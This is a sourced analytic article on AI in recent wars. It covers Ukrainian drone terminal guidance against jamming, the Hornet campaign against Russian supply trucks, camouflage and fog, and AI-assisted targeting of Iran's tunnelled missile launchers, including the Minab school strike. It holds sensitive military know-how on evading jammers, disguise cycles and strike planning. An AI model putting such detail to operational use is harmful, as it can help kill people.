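Even weekly repainting achieves little against a model that generalises well. Newdick raises the opposite possibility, that programmers could put enormous effort into computer vision and gain little once another pattern appears. The TNO result suggests that programmers have some advantage, at least against disguises that a computer can imitate.

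The formula also leaves out the possibility that retraining makes striped trucks easier to find than green ones. Suppose a retrained model finds 95% of striped trucks and 80% of green ones. If a new pattern cuts detection to 40% for a week, and detection then rises to 95% for the next 23 days, the average is 82%, slightly worse for the Russians than leaving the trucks green. With these numbers, they would have to repaint at least every 25 days or so to keep the average from exceeding 80%.

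Repainting also takes time and labour, while copying a new model onto another drone takes almost none. If workshops can paint 50 of 1,000 trucks a day, the last one is finished on day 20. If the attacker notices the first truck and updates its drones a week later, the pattern is obsolete before most of the fleet has it. The defender gets 1,225 truck-days of protection, compared with 7,000 if every truck had been repainted overnight. Tyres and branches avoid most of this delay because a crew can rearrange them in a few minutes without a workshop.

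Some disguises keep working however often the machine is retrained, because an army truck can look exactly like a civilian one. On the roads of occupied Ukraine, which military and civilian traffic share, the attacker needs other evidence, such as where the truck was loaded, or must choose between letting military trucks through and killing civilian drivers.

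## What has AI guidance changed in Ukraine?

Terminal guidance, in which AI steers a drone on its final approach, is the clearest case of AI changing what a weapon can do in Ukraine. Camouflage works against a drone's camera, but many drones fail because jammers, hills or trees cut the radio link to their pilot, often in the last seconds before impact. Terminal guidance removes much of that weakness, because the drone can keep steering towards its target after the link is lost.

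### How terminal guidance works

The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers by live video and needs a signal until impact. According to CSIS, Russian troops protect valuable vehicles with portable jammers that drown out the signal within 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds with nobody steering it. Terrain can also block the signal. If a truck stands just behind a row of 20-metre trees and the pilot is several kilometres away on flat ground, the trees cut the signal once the drone drops to about treetop height. Even a working signal can be delayed by two to three seconds. A truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at a place the truck has already left.

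The VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, deals with these problems in stages. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows the signal strength relative to the noise. If jamming breaks the link on the way, a cruise mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot locks on to a target, the software takes over and can follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 km/h. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone towards thinner armour.

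The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a drone guidance module that costs $50 to $100. In the module, one algorithm tracks the target from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network updates the target's outline as it moves.

The longer range of recognition software matters because the drone has to lock on to its target before a jammer cuts its link to the pilot. At the old range of 300 metres, the drone was at the edge of the jammer's reach when it locked on. The new average of 1 kilometre leaves 700 metres to spare. However, terminal guidance doesn't help when foliage hides the target from the pilot.

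### How much it helps

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that one or two drones now often do a job that used to take eight or nine. These findings are consistent. If each drone succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p drones on average for one hit, which is about eight drones at 12% and 1.3 at 75%. The second finding may therefore just restate the first, so it adds little evidence.

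The figures come from CSIS's interviews with officials and manufacturers, not from a trial comparing drones with and without the software against the same targets. Manufacturers have an interest in high numbers, and officers tend to remember striking successes. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) reported the study when it came out in March 2025, so the figures are also nearly two years old. The interviews are good evidence that guidance helps a lot, but weaker evidence of exactly how much.

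The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS found that highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50% of the time, so with a rise to 70–80% they would hit 1.4 to 2.7 times as often. A pilot who started at 10% would hit seven or eight times as often. Soldiers can learn to use the guided systems in half an hour to a day, which may matter more to a large army than the improvement for its best pilots.

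The old and new rates may also count different flights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 drones crash or lose their link before the pilot can lock on, and that guidance brings 75% of the rest to the target. A manufacturer could truthfully report a 75% hit rate, even though only 45 of the 100 drones hit their targets. A drone that hits a tank may also disable it without destroying it, because CSIS says the software will probably reach a tank or a trench, but not necessarily its most vulnerable point.

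Few drones had AI guidance software at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Human pilots were responsible for most of what drones had done to both armies up to then.

### Hunting trucks far behind the front

Ukraine had used mid-range drones against air defences, command posts and ammunition dumps for well over a year before it began a concerted campaign against supply trucks in April 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics*. The best-known weapon in the campaign is the Hornet, which costs about $5,000, carries a 5-kilogram warhead and can fly up to 200 kilometres. Soldiers of Ukraine's Azov Corps added a Starlink satellite terminal to the Hornet, which extended the drone's range and made it harder to jam.

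Forsal.pl's *Ukraina demoluje logistykę Rosjan jak nigdy. To zasługa dronów Hornet* reports that the Hornet's software shows the operator possible targets in green, those the operator has picked out in purple, and the one the operator chooses to attack in red. Its developers trained the software to tell military vehicles, including fuel tankers, from civilian ones.

Several outside groups have counted the strikes, including the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank; Tochnyi, an open-source group; and ACLED, which collects data on conflicts worldwide. ACLED's *Ukraine’s drone campaign is dismantling Russia’s military supply network* (2026) covers the crossings into Crimea and a strip along the R-280, a 700-kilometre highway from Russia to Crimea through the occupied south.

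| Who counted | What they counted | Results for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISW, as reported by Forsal.pl | Mid-range strikes on all targets | 41 in January, 61 in February, 115 in March |
| Tochnyi, as reported by Kyiv Independent | Strikes on supply vehicles that it could locate from footage | 55 in April, 130 in May |
| ACLED | Attacks of all kinds along the R-280 and the Crimean crossings | 46 in March, 80 in April, 361 from January to June |

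These counts measure different things, but together they leave little doubt that the campaign grew quickly. ACLED's count fell in the middle of May, when Russia closed the R-280 to military traffic and introduced escorted convoys, but Tochnyi's more than doubled that month. The trucks may have moved to roads outside ACLED's strip. Ukraine then attacked the bypasses, the bridges and the temporary crossings Russia built to replace them. By about the start of June, its drones had struck at a border checkpoint more than 205 kilometres from their operators, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment*.

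None of the counts gives a hit rate, because drones that miss rarely appear in published footage. 24 Канал's *ВСУ массированно запускают милдстрайк Hornet по россиянам* reported in September that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, far more than the number of strikes in any of the counts. Nobody outside the Ukrainian forces can tell how many missed and how many made hits that weren't filmed.

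The campaign hurt Russian supply. Filling stations in Sevastopol ran out of petrol, and the occupation governor of Kherson region restricted traffic on the R-280. Its effect on the Russian advance is less clear. ISW's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) found that Russia took an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, down from 9.76 in the same months of 2025. Most of the 2026 period came before the hunt for trucks intensified, so the hunt can't explain much of the slowdown. ISW also credits better Ukrainian planning, attacks on Russian air defences and drone crews, and SpaceX's decision in February to cut off Russian forces' access to Starlink.

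AI's contribution is just as hard to isolate, because the Hornet was also cheap, had a satellite link and flew through air defences that Ukraine had spent months destroying. Its targets were unusually exposed. American aircrews over Laos had to search for roads under a jungle canopy, whereas lorries on the R-280 travel along a mapped highway. Recognising a fuel tanker there is much easier for software than finding a gun in a wood.

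Even with AI, these drones still depend on communications links. The war reporter David Axe writes in *Росіяни не встигають дійти до фронту* that new limits on Ukraine's use of Starlink and Starshield terminals were hampering mid-range strikes by November 2026.

### The position that robots captured

On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had, for the first time, taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. He said the Russian soldiers surrendered and Ukraine lost nobody. CounterVortex's *Ukrainian robots break through Russian lines* notes that he did not give a precise location. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how strong the position was or how long Ukraine kept it. Experts told The Moscow Times (2026) that the announcement was mainly a public relations move, though they also thought unmanned systems were already changing tactics and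 strategy.

The robots were remote-controlled, not autonomous. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* compares the operation with the remote-controlled attack near Lyptsi in 2024. The capture shows that remote control can keep infantry out of some assaults. Most ground robots, however, do supply and evacuation work. According to RBC-Ukraine, they carried out over 10,200 of these tasks in April, each a journey that a soldier might otherwise have had to make under fire.

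### Crossing the kill zone

Drones threaten anything that moves in a strip on either side of the front, which soldiers call the "kill zone". In May 2026, the Institute for the Study of War put its depth at 15 to 25 kilometres and said neither army could gather large forces within 30 kilometres of the front.

Since 2025, Russia has attacked mainly by infiltration. One to three men on foot slip past thinly held Ukrainian positions, using woods, buildings and underground passages, and head for a meeting point in the rear. Once enough men have gathered, usually about a squad, they attack a strongpoint. *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the method was still in use near Lyman at the end of November 2026, where a Ukrainian brigade described groups of two to four.

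Here the attacker is hiding from the defender's drones. Infiltration is therefore evidence that concealment still works against modern sensors, but not that it always favours the defender.

Walking makes soldiers harder to notice but keeps them in danger for longer. At 3 km/h, 20 kilometres takes nearly seven hours, and many groups presumably take much longer because they stop to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drones have a 30% chance of finding and hitting a group in each hour it is moving. The group's chance of surviving seven hours is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. If bad weather halves the hourly risk to 15%, the chance of survival rises to 0.85⁷, or about 32%, which is four times as high because the lower risk applies in every hour.

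### Fog, leaves and cellars

Reports from Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine that Russia was trying to capture in late 2025, describe an increase of about that size. ISW's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* cites a senior Ukrainian officer who said that 30 to 40 Russians could infiltrate the city in rain or fog, but no more than 10 in fair weather. In thick fog, some entered on motorcycles and in other vehicles.

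Dymko Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian sergeant who led a reconnaissance drone team in Pokrovsk, describes in Dnes.bg's *Украйна се нуждае от нещо повече от дронове, за да спре Русия* how cloud hung between 100 and 300 metres above the ground, too thick for any thermal camera to see through. On many days his team could not fly at all, and drones flown under the cloud were easy to spot and shoot down. On clear days the crew relied on local knowledge. They had studied Pokrovsk so closely that when Russia fed the drone a false satellite position, they could work out its real location from the shape of the land.

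ISW says fog contributed to Russia's advance in Pokrovsk but was not the decisive reason for it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine dominates with drones—until fog arrives in Pokrovsk* (2025) blames the advance on a shortage of Ukrainian infantry, who can fight in fog when drones can't. RBC-Ukraine reports that small-arms fights caused most of the Russian casualties that Ukraine reported in the city during two foggy days in late November. Pokrovsk fell, but nearby Dobropillia held out through similar weather.

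Ukraine has since found ways to fight in fog. In November 2025 one brigade placed ground robots behind the attackers' line of advance to detect vehicles, then launched first-person-view drones at what they found, according to 24 Канал's *У тумані, де "сліпнуть" дрони*. A year later, on 13 November 2026, Russia sent tanks and other armoured vehicles north through fog towards Kramatorsk. Axe reports in *Росіяни втратили головну перевагу на фронті* that the fog halved the number of Ukrainian drone flights that day and hid one column long enough for it to unload its infantry. But Ukraine also had larger Dart drones with thermal cameras, and one regiment says it used them to hit ten vehicles and 30 soldiers. Axe's articles differ on which column those vehicles belonged to.

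Zhluktenko's thermal cameras failed in conditions that sound much like those in which the Darts succeeded. Distance may explain the difference. If fog absorbed half of a tank's heat signal every 100 metres, a camera 300 metres away would still receive an eighth of it, but one a kilometre away would receive only about a thousandth. A drone flying close to a known road could therefore see a tank that a reconnaissance drone high above the cloud could not. Axe points out in *The Winter Fog Has Arrived. Expect Russian Tanks* that thermal cameras also cost more, and that most small drones on both sides still have simple daylight cameras. Hitting a vehicle in fog is now possible, but more expensive than in clear weather.

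There has also been less fog this year. Axe cites a mapper who counted 37 foggy days from last winter into spring but only seven so far this autumn. Russia has failed to repeat last year's breakthroughs, but we can't tell how much the better cameras contributed to that because the weather was also clearer.

A spokeswoman for Ukraine's 152nd Brigade said in early November 2026 that the greatest danger to its soldiers was losing their natural camouflage as the leaves fell, according to Вільне Радіо's *На Покровський напрямок прийшли осінні морози й туман* (2026). They had to match their clothing to whatever leaves were left in each tree line. On the two most recent foggy days, the Russians opposite had tried to move one man at a time. In late autumn, troops therefore lose the leaves that hid them in summer, though fog gives them cover on some days.

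Vehicles that stay still under cover are difficult to find in any season. Adevărul's *Echipajele ucrainene de drone „afumă” tancurile rusești în ascunzătorile lor* reports that thermal cameras quickly pick up a moving vehicle, but one parked underground can be hard to detect. A Ukrainian team nevertheless found and attacked four tanks and seven infantry fighting vehicles in their underground shelters by combining drone flights with intercepted radio signals from the vehicles' crews or commanders.

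Attackers can sometimes escape even after drones find them. On 25 November 2026, a Ukrainian brigade reported stopping 11 infantrymen and two armoured vehicles that had used bad weather to approach Dobropillia. A drone patrol spotted them, but mines stopped the second vehicle and the survivors scattered into the nearest tree line, according to Моримух in *ЗСУ зупинили російський наступ на Добропілля за допомогою FPV-дронів і мінних загороджень*.

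### Evolution or revolution?

CNAS, a Washington think tank, concluded in a 2024 report that drones had transformed the battlefield in an "evolutionary rather than revolutionary fashion". People still flew most of them, they were not broadly networked, and small drones had only local effects. Each side also quickly copied the other's innovations, partly because much of the technology was commercial, so neither gained a decisive edge.

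Some of those reasons have since weakened. In August 2025 Ukraine made Delta, its shared battlefield software, mandatory for all units, and a drone strike on a fuel tanker 150 kilometres behind the front has more than a local effect. The argument about copying has held up better. In January 2026 Russian drones were attacking vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the Ukrainian front, according to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*.

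Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister writing for the Carnegie Endowment in April 2026, argues that the changes do amount to a revolution. His test is whether established ways of fighting have stopped producing the results armies expect. He notes that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's personnel but cause over 80% of enemy casualties, and that control of the sky by manned aircraft no longer protects troops from small drones flying below the aircraft. Massed forces usually take losses before they meet the enemy's ground units. But he is cautious about AI, writing that fully autonomous weapons often fall short of expectations and that most of the intelligence behind drone warfare is still human.

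Much of the disagreement comes from using different tests. CNAS looked partly at whether drones had given either side a decisive edge, while Zagorodnyuk asks whether armies can still fight in the old way. Drones could make the old way of attacking disastrous without giving either side victory. Zagorodnyuk's evidence on massed assaults is strong, but he describes armies responding by spreading out and hiding in small groups, which is an extreme form of what Biddle says skilled armies have done since the First World War. The change therefore looks smaller than the word "revolution" suggests.

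Zagorodnyuk thinks the new weapons currently favour defence because attackers have to move and gather. Russia needed 22 months to take Pokrovsk. In 2025 it gained an average of 13.2 square kilometres a day, or about 4,800 over the year, which is less than 1% of Ukraine.

Attacks can still succeed when the attacker first clears away the defender's drones. In March 2026, Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions. ISW thinks Ukraine had first suppressed the drone crews in that sector, and a Russian blogger claimed that Ukraine had flown 300 to 400 drones over a small area at once. But such gains have been hard to extend. Вільне Радіо reports that Ukraine retook 96.2 square kilometres in October 2026 and lost about 86, a net gain of about 10 square kilometres.

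## How did AI-assisted targeting perform against Iran's tunnels and mobile launchers?

Iran's missile launchers were a harder test for AI-assisted targeting than the supply trucks Ukraine's drones hunted, because the launchers could wait inside mountains while the trucks had to keep driving on mapped highways. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, with its missile force among their main targets, and bombed for nearly 40 days until a ceasefire in early April. Regular exchanges of fire resumed on 8 July, according to Dovhaniuk's article *Bloomberg* on the Ukrainian news site Babel.

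### What Maven and Claude did

Maven began in 2017 as a set of algorithms for sorting drone video. American staff used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, against Iran. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying the system replaced eight or nine separate systems. An officer can click on a target, and the software suggests which unit should strike it, with which munition and from which direction.

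The system still depends on slower work by people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the steps. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. Specialists match targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders for units. Maven shortens several of these steps and proposes new targets by checking fresh information against the military's databases. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. He also said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

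Claude, Anthropic's large language model, has been part of Maven since late 2024, but accounts of its role differ. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal list of Claude's uses that includes intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. Defense One argues instead that Claude is an add-on that helps an operator work with Maven's other models and does not itself recommend targets, partly because Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than any large language model. The disagreement may be partly about terms, since a program that turns an officer's question into a ranked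 list could count as either an interface or a source of targets. Klare reports that Anthropic had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and that by May the Pentagon had barred the company and recruited OpenAI and others to take over its role.

The American military has not published how many targets Maven proposed, how many of its proposals people rejected, or how many turned out to be wrong. Without those numbers, outsiders can't calculate how often the system raised false alarms, let alone what Claude contributed.

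The pace of the bombing is much better documented. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and US Central Command counted more than 13,000 by 6 April, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*. That is an average of about 325 a day after the first day. The first day was probably so much faster because staff had listed many fixed targets before the war, and that list would not have included a truck in a barn. The total is a poor measure of the launcher hunt, because the White House's April count included only about 450 ballistic missile targets, or roughly 3.5% of the total, though one such target could be a base with many launchers inside.

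### How Iran hid its launchers

Analysts estimate that Iran has dozens of underground missile bases, which it calls "missile cities". The one near Yazd, in central Iran, extends roughly 500 metres into a granite mountain, according to a regime insider quoted in The Irish Times' *Inside Iran's underground missile cities* (2026). Nicole Grajewski of Sciences Po, a university in Paris, says the late head of Iran's missile force came back from North Korea convinced that such bases could make up for weak air defences. The bases protect launchers from strikes and hide them from satellites, which can photograph the tunnel entrance but not the trucks behind it.

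Crews did as much work as possible before leaving the tunnel. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* describes a checklist that takes as little as an hour and includes loading the missile and entering data on its target, the weather and the shape of the Earth. A crew could then set up and fire in as little as 10 minutes at a launch site it had prepared and trained on. Setting up on a roadside or in a field could add 30 minutes. After launch, satellites detected the missile's heat, and the crew had to hide a vehicle up to 20 metres long.

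Other launchers stayed outside the bases, in barns and thickets and under bridges. Crews had trained to work largely on their own and could load missiles with requisitioned civilian cranes. But a drone could find these launchers by following the trucks that brought new missiles.

After a 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, Iran also gave provincial commanders more power to act independently, in what it calls a "mosaic" defence. At the start of the 2026 war, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of its most senior officers. Western intelligence assessments described by The Spokesman-Review found that the advance planning had limited the disruption.

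### Early success against the launch crews

The campaign worked well at first. Within four days, Iran's ballistic missile launches had fallen 86% from the first day's level and its drone launches 73%, according to General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, in figures published by the US Department of War. The United Arab Emirates counted up to 165 ballistic missiles fired at it on the first day and seven on the sixth.

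An article in Real Clear Defense (2026) points out that launchers were Iran's weak point because it had a limited number of them and they had to leave their bases to fire. Israel had destroyed the air defences around many of the bases in 2025, so drones could now wait above the tunnels. "They are being caught as they are emerging," Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies said in March. Drones watching an entrance continuously left none of the gaps in surveillance that protect a launcher exposed only briefly. At bases they had located, the attackers also collapsed some entrances and apparently left others open, so that crews had to come out where drones were already watching.

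Launches fell by a larger percentage than launchers did, even by Israel's count. By 9 March Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300 launchers, about 64% of the 470 it thought Iran had at the start of the war. If the remaining 36% fired 14% as many missiles as on the first day, each launcher was firing about 40% as often. Some crews were probably staying underground because leaving was dangerous, another case of virtual attrition. Iran may also have been saving missiles after an unusually heavy first day.

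### Why the missiles kept coming

Most of the fall in launches came in the first four days. On 19 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said missile attacks had fallen by 90%, only slightly more than the 86% Caine had reported two weeks earlier, though American forces had struck thousands more targets in between. JINSA's *Buried But Not Out, Iran's Ballistic Missiles Remain Potent Threat Despite Airstrikes* reports that Iran fired about 80 missiles at Israel on the first day and then 10 to 20 a day over the following weeks.

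Iran kept this up partly by firing longer-range missiles from deeper inside the country. *U.S. and Israel Have Pounded—but Not Eliminated—Iran's Missile Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that each of Iran's independent missile commands needed to fire only one or two missiles a day. Crews could wait until no aircraft were near, then rush a launcher out or clear a blocked tunnel. By then, American or Israeli aircraft had bombed the Yazd base, 500 miles from the coast, at least three times.

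The newspaper could not establish whether Yazd was still firing in late March. Residents later said it had fired until the last moments before the ceasefire, and people in Kermanshah province, in the west, described launches from bombed sites only hours after the attack. Residents can see and hear missiles leaving a base, though they can't inspect it. Grajewski independently noticed the same pattern of strikes on a base followed by launches from it.

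The remaining missiles also did more damage on average. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reviewed published strike data and found that a larger share were hitting their targets than early in the war. Iran had shifted from military targets to oil facilities, hotels and civilian areas, which were less well defended.

### How many launchers and missiles survived?

Officials leaked several damage estimates to journalists after the first month. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported American and Israeli figures from early April in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Two articles in May gave new American assessments. They were The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (reprinted from The Washington Post) and The Irish Times' *US intelligence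 shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (reprinted from The New York Times). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran, gave lower numbers in *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026). The latest American estimate is in World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

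| Date | Who estimated | Launchers Iran still had | Missiles Iran still had | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late March | Israeli military | 140 of 470 usable (30%) | no figure | Hindustan Times |
| Early April | US intelligence | about half | no percentage | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April | Israeli military | 20–25% usable | just over 1,000 of the 2,500 that could reach Israel | Britzky and colleagues; FDD |
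| Early May | US intelligence | 70–75% of mobile launchers | about 70% | The Philadelphia Inquirer; The Irish Times |
| Late May | FDD | about half | half to two-thirds | FDD |
| Mid-November | US intelligence | no figure | 1,500–2,500 | World Israel News |

The May assessments also found that Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites, which were at least partly working, and to 30 of the 33 sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

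American leaders publicly claimed much greater damage than the leaks suggested. Hegseth declared on 8 April that the campaign had left Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come". In early May President Donald Trump put Iran's remaining missiles at 18 or 19%. Cooper told the Senate the following week that the press reports of 70% were "not accurate", but he gave no alternative figure. The leaks came from anonymous officials and nobody outside government can check them, but several newspapers obtained similar figures, and Iran kept firing.

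Much of the gap between the launcher estimates comes from how each side counted launchers trapped underground. In late March Israel said it had put about 330 of the 470 out of action, roughly half by destroying them and half by striking the tunnel entrances in front of them. That makes about 165 destroyed, 165 trapped and 140 usable. Counting only usable launchers leaves Iran with 30% of the 470, and including trapped ones leaves it with 65%. The lower figure is a better guide to how many missiles Iran could fire the next day, and the higher one to what it would have a month later, after its crews had cleared the tunnels.

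Even 65% is below the American estimate for May, so digging out can't be the whole explanation. Crews may also have repaired damaged launchers. Israel may have counted some decoys or damaged trucks as destroyed launchers. The two countries may also have started from different totals, since Israel tends to count only missiles that can reach its territory.

The missile estimates are harder to reconcile. According to Bloomberg, Iran had fired at least 1,850 ballistic missiles by mid-April. If it had started with only 2,500, no more than about 26% could have been left, even if the bombing had destroyed none. The American figure of 70% must therefore be based on a much larger starting stock, and it included short-range and cruise missiles. FDD objects that combining such different weapons hides the damage to the most dangerous ones.

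The November estimates of Iran's arsenal are also hard to reconcile with the prewar ones. The Times of Israel's *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month* relays Western intelligence estimates that Iran had at least 1,700 ballistic missiles left and was making up to 50 a month, about half its prewar rate. It had fired at least 2,200 since February. Even if Iran made 50 a month throughout the war, about 425 in all, it must have started with roughly 3,500 plus however many the bombing destroyed. But NDTV's *Trump's Iran 'Knocked Out' Claim Blown Up By US Intel* cites prewar estimates of 6,000 to 8,000 short-range missiles alone. Unless the bombing destroyed several thousand missiles, the prewar estimates were too high or the November ones are too low.

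Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst quoted in *Iran producing 50 ballistic missiles monthly, has stockpile of 1,700 missiles* (Rosenberg, 2026), calls the public estimates "all over the map" because nobody is sure how many weapons Iran had at the start or has built since. American officials have low confidence in their own estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. They can't tell how many work, how many are in storage and how many Iran could still dig out.

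The strikes damaged Iran's missile industry but did not destroy it. Hegseth said in April that American strikes had finished destroying it, but Croucher's *How Iran can still build missiles* (2026) reports that the largest plants are still out of action and that Iran is assembling missiles from parts it stockpiled before the war or can still buy abroad. Satellite images from November show digging and new buildings at two major missile sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Satellite Images Reveal New Construction Near Iran Missile Sites* (2026).

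### What protected the launchers

Rock protected launchers even when the attackers knew which mountain to bomb. A person close to the Iranian government told the Financial Times that no bomber could do much to a base more than 70 metres underground. This source had reason to exaggerate, but launches from bombed bases suggest the claim was at least partly true.

The attackers were also short of suitable bombs. The Pentagon held back some of its bunker-busting munitions for possible wars with North Korea and China, according to the New York Times account, so at many bases it tried to seal the entrances instead of destroying what was inside. Jonathan Ruhe of JINSA, an American institute that supports close military ties with Israel, says that striking the entrances blocks a base completely but only temporarily. The attackers attacked bulldozers to slow Iran's efforts to dig the entrances out,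 but couldn't stop the digging. Some launchers therefore survived because the Pentagon saved bombs for possible wars elsewhere, and with a larger stock the attackers might have destroyed more of the shallower bases.

The role of decoys is much less certain. Grajewski lists them as one of three possible explanations for the launches that followed strikes, along with fast digging and repairs. Nobody has published a count, so decoys might have drawn a small share of the strikes, as NATO found in Kosovo, or a large one.

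Sensors covered some bases far better than others. Decker Eveleth of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, says that bases near the western border were more vulnerable because drones could stay overhead and hit launchers as they came out. Suppressing bases deep inland was harder because it required continuous operations over a long distance. The comparison is useful because the attackers presumably used much the same software in both places but did better where they could watch continuously. They also flew more missions in the west and south, however, so continuous surveillance may not explain the whole difference.

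The tunnels that made Iran's launchers hard to find also made damage hard to judge from above. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that their depth and redundancy made a full assessment nearly impossible. Similarly, Gulf News' *Iran's mysterious underground complex* notes that satellite images of a large new complex at Behjatabad show the construction but not what Iran will keep there.

By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to sources cited by O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Two months earlier, American intelligence had concluded that Iran still had at least 70% of its mobile launchers. These could both be true because a target list contains only what someone has found and thinks worth striking, and faster AI software can't add a launcher that no sensor has recorded. Despite its title, O'Connor's article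 cites former officials who say the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended.

Patricia Brennan, an American air force officer, makes the best case for AI in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. She argues that the war showed the value of systems that combine hundreds of intelligence sources and recommend targets at unprecedented speed. One general told reporters that AI had cut the time it takes to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This large gain mainly protects aircraft and doesn't help find launchers.

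No public evidence separates AI's contribution from the attackers' other advantages. They controlled much of the sky, kept drones over the western bases and had files on fixed targets from before the war. A drone crew that sees a launcher leave a tunnel may not need Maven to identify it. To measure the software's effect, researchers would need to compare strike times with and without it, against similar launchers in similar places.

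The American campaign against the Houthis in 2025 is a rough comparison. The Houthis, an armed movement allied with Iran, control much of northern Yemen and had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. Between mid-March and early May, American forces struck about 1,000 targets, roughly as many as they later struck in Iran on the first day. Two of Britzky and colleagues' sources said that Iran's practice of firing and moving its launchers caused the same kind of tracking problem as in Yemen. The Houthis also shot down several of the large drones that watch for launchers, which Iran was much less able to do because its air defences were broken. The Houthis stopped attacking American ships under a truce that Oman arranged, but they kept firing missiles at Israel. Both campaigns left mobile launchers in use, even though the one against Iran was far faster. However, Iran is much larger than Yemen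 and had many more launchers.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children. Iran's count was at least 168, according to Chatham House, and Defense One puts it at 175.

The school building was once part of the military base next door. It was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense One, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change and the school became a target. Anyone who lived nearby would have known it was a school, but an accurate missile and a fast planning system could not correct the mistake.

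Sources disagree about whether AI contributed to the error. Klare cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he calls AI's role unclear. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they blamed on human error. Defense One infers that Maven let staff select targets faster than they could check the data behind them. That is plausible, but people could make the same mistake without AI by trusting an old file.

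Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames the pace of targeting. He estimates an average of around 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, which leaves just under three minutes for each. That calculation understates the time available, since several teams can work at once and staff had prepared many targets long before. But the preparation doesn't help if nobody rechecks an old entry before the strike, and Arquilla says nobody looked at recent satellite images of the school.

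Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which merely copies existing procedures can speed up these errors. He also said militaries rarely ask for AI tools designed to prevent civilian harm. By late November the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation, which might show whether the software proposed the school as a target or only passed on an outdated entry.

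## Can mass surveillance replace local knowledge?

An army can fill gaps in its files, like the one at Minab, by asking local people, or it can try to watch a place so closely that it doesn't need to ask. Israel had watched Gaza for years before the war that began on 7 October 2023, so Gaza is the best available test of how much surveillance can achieve.

### Why local knowledge is hard to collect

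The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner could never gather all the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it concerns passing circumstances that only someone on the spot notices. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by knowing which cargo vessels are about to sail half-empty. The shipper could tell a ministry about a ship, but it would have left before a statistician recorded it. In a war, the equivalent might be knowing that a bridge washed out this morning or that a stranger is staying with the baker.

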